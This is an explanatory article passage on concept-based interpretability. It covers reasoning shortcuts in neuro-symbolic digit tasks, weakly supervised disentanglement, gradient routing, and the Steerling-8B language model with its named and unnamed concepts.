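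A leakage score of zero on one task does not show that a module contains no information about other factors. Suppose the "shape" module also stores an object's vertical position, and the task is to predict whether the object is on the left or the right. Vertical position doesn't help with that prediction, so the leakage score is zero. Marconato and colleagues conclude that zero leakage implies that the module contains no information about the other factors, but their argument applies the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction.

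Labels therefore ensure part of the fourth claim, that a module predicts something a person recognizes, but not that the module carries no other information. Every concept must also be annotated on many examples, ideally by the people who will use the network, because a term like "intraepithelial" is useful in an explanation to a doctor but not to most patients.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

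To reduce labeling, some designers label only the final answers, and sometimes they also supply the rule that connects concepts to those answers. Whether this is enough for the modules to learn the intended concepts depends on the rule.

In a standard test, each example shows two handwritten digits and gives their sum. One module reads each digit separately, and a second step combines the two readings. If the module gave 3 and 4 the same value, two 3s and two 4s would produce the same answer, but their sums are 6 and 8. A network that gets every sum right must therefore give each digit its own value. If the combining step is ordinary addition, that value has to be the digit itself, because two equal digits add up to twice that digit.

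If the task is only to tell whether the sum is odd or even, a module that outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one always leads to the right answer. For example, 3 and 8 become 1 and 0, whose sum is odd, like that of 3 and 8. The module represents parity, although the designer intended it to recognize digits. Such solutions are called *reasoning shortcuts*.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the idea to networks that learn the rule as well as the concepts. With digits from 0 to 4, they count about 100,000 shortcuts for the parity task. They also prove that if a task has no shortcuts that assign definite concepts to each input, every network that perfectly fits the data recovers the intended concepts, up to their order and a renaming of their values, along with a rule adjusted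 to match. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the network cannot improve its predictions by spreading probability across concepts that lead to different answers.

Their experiments show how the two tasks differ. Scores run from 0 to 1. None of these models had labels for the digits.

| Model | Sums: answers | Sums: digits | Parity: answers | Parity: digits |
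|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck, rule learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, rule learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The digit module received one image at a time, so no information about the other digit could reach it. Even with this favorable wiring, the module learned a wrong concept whenever the task allowed one.

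A network that has learned a shortcut can fail when the data change. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck on a parity task with no examples of an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can solve the training examples by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, which gives 1 for odd followed by even and 0 for two digits of the same parity. Even followed by odd gives −1, a value that never occurred in training. The score for correct answers was 0.01 on these pairs and 0.99 on familiar ones. Training with labels for all the digits raised the score on the new pairs to 0.40, and adding direct training on the rule raised it to 0.97.

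Task knowledge can thus guarantee the third claim, that each variable carries one factor, if the task has no shortcuts. It can also guarantee the fourth if the designer supplies the rule, since a variable used as a 3 in ordinary addition has to mean 3. If the rule is learned, someone must still match the variables to names. Training on several tasks that share concepts can eliminate some shortcuts if the tasks differ enough.

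### Pairs of examples

Training on pairs of images can identify factors without naming them. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider pairs that share some factors and differ in others, such as two-ball images in which only one ball has moved. In the rotated code behind the impossibility theorem, moving x₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed two latent variables. If a learner is told that only one factor changed, it can reject that code.

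"Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" proves that knowing how many factors changed between two images is enough to recover the factors, even without knowing which ones changed. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and that the changes vary enough across pairs to single out each factor. The paper's practical method estimates which latent variables changed and makes the two images share the rest. With it, researchers can also choose good models by training loss, which had not worked for the fully unsupervised methods.

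This establishes the third claim, and the pairs determine which factors it applies to. Pairs of photographs taken before and after someone dims a lamp favor brightness as a variable, while pairs that differ only in the amount of blue light favor red, green and blue as separate variables. People's concepts can influence the factors through how people produce or select the changes, but if the pairs are successive frames of a video, the factors are whatever happens to change separately in the world.

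The 2021 theorem on data augmentation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which supplied the definition of block-identifiability, needs less detail and recovers less. A program alters each image, for example by recoloring or cropping it, and an encoder learns to give both versions the same code while keeping the codes of different images spread out. The theorem shows that the code recovers, as one block, all the factors that the alterations leave unchanged, even if those factors influence the altered ones. It assumes that the code has the right number of dimensions and that each of the remaining factors sometimes changes.

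This establishes the second claim for a single block. It needs no labels, but the choice of alterations determines what the block contains. Recoloring, for example, removes color from the block, which suits sorting chairs by shape but not sorting apples by ripeness.

### Choosing which examples train which module

A designer can also control which examples update each part of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call this *gradient routing*. In one demonstration, they trained an autoencoder to redraw images of handwritten digits from a short code, which they split in half. Errors on digits 0 to 4 adjusted the encoder only through the top half of the code, and errors on 5 to 9 only through the bottom half. The decoder received both halves.

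To check the split, the researchers trained a second decoder on the bottom half alone. It could redraw digits 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4, so the information about the lower digits was mostly in the top half. The check is necessary because both halves still receive every image, and a 3 shares strokes with an 8. A module can therefore respond to features of digits that were not routed to it during training. They also added penalties to the training objective, including one on large values in the code, so the result does not come from routing alone.

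Routing brings the module closer to the fourth claim, because a person chose the category before training. It requires one coarse label per example, much less than a full set of concept annotations. But it comes with no theorem, and the top half could encode the lower digits in any way.

### A language model with named concepts

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its context, to human concepts and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built and tested it.

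The labels came from software. An automated pipeline extracted tags from millions of documents, grouped them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to mark which concepts occur in each passage of the training text. A concept module then sits just before the model's last layer. It divides the internal vector h into a part k̂ from the named concepts, a part û from a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and a remainder ε:

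h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û.

The last layer is linear, so the contributions of the three parts add up exactly to a word's score. This would be true even if the module misidentified the concepts, because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out of h. Suppose a word's score is 10, with 4 from named concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. If the module mistakenly assigned 7 to the named concepts, the remainder would be −2 and the total would still be 10. Whether the concepts matter depends on training, which randomly drops the remainder and sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with the labeled ones.

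Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of this kind, varying the amount of computation by a factor of a thousand. All four of their measures improved with scale: how well the models predicted the labeled concepts, how independent the named and unnamed parts were, how much of each score came from concepts, and how well each concept's favored words matched its name. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

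The measure of how much of a score comes from concepts counts named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts contributed 1 to a score, unnamed concepts 8, and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, although named concepts contributed only 10%. An improvement on this measure therefore doesn't show that the model relies more on concepts people can name.

The researchers also gave nine annotators lists of words characteristic of 100 concepts and asked them to name the concepts. The annotators judged the concept recognizable in 55% of their responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from.

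| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The pipeline | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that many of the names suit the text they describe, but it does not test the model's own variables. For those, a language model judged whether the words that a concept's direction promotes match the concept's name.

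Madsen and colleagues recognize that a named concept can leak information its label doesn't mention. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender, so its effect on the output is exact but its label is incomplete. They replace predictions with labels during training to discourage this, but none of their four measures tests for it directly. A direct test would compare what the variable and its label each reveal about the next word. The module's more than 33,000 concept directions must also overlap, because they share a vector with far fewer dimensions, yet Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction.

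### Do modules need existing words?

One could reply that a module can be useful without matching any existing word. People can learn new concepts, as visitors to Manhattan do when they soon start to think in terms of uptown and crosstown. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary, which suggests that people may need to learn new concepts from the networks.

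Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts give the reply some support. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts that the model learned without labels, including British spelling, the word for "you" across six languages, and broken Unicode (the garbled characters that appear when software misreads text). Few people have a single word for the last two, but a short phrase makes them clear. The developer chose these examples, so they don't show how many of the unnamed concepts are this easy to describe.

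Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, points out that concepts imposed by people can make a model easier to interpret but can also limit what it discovers. Fixing these concepts too early may merge distinctions that the model would otherwise have learned. Concepts that come from the model avoid this problem but may differ from the way people organize the world. Shani considers neither choice better in general.

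The reply is strongest for controlling a network, since moving a ball by resetting its whole block does not require familiar axes. It is weaker for predicting what a module will mean, because a person can learn an unfamiliar concept only after examining the trained network, and may have to start again with the next one. Shani cites comparisons of sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds, in which only a fraction of the features consistently reappeared.
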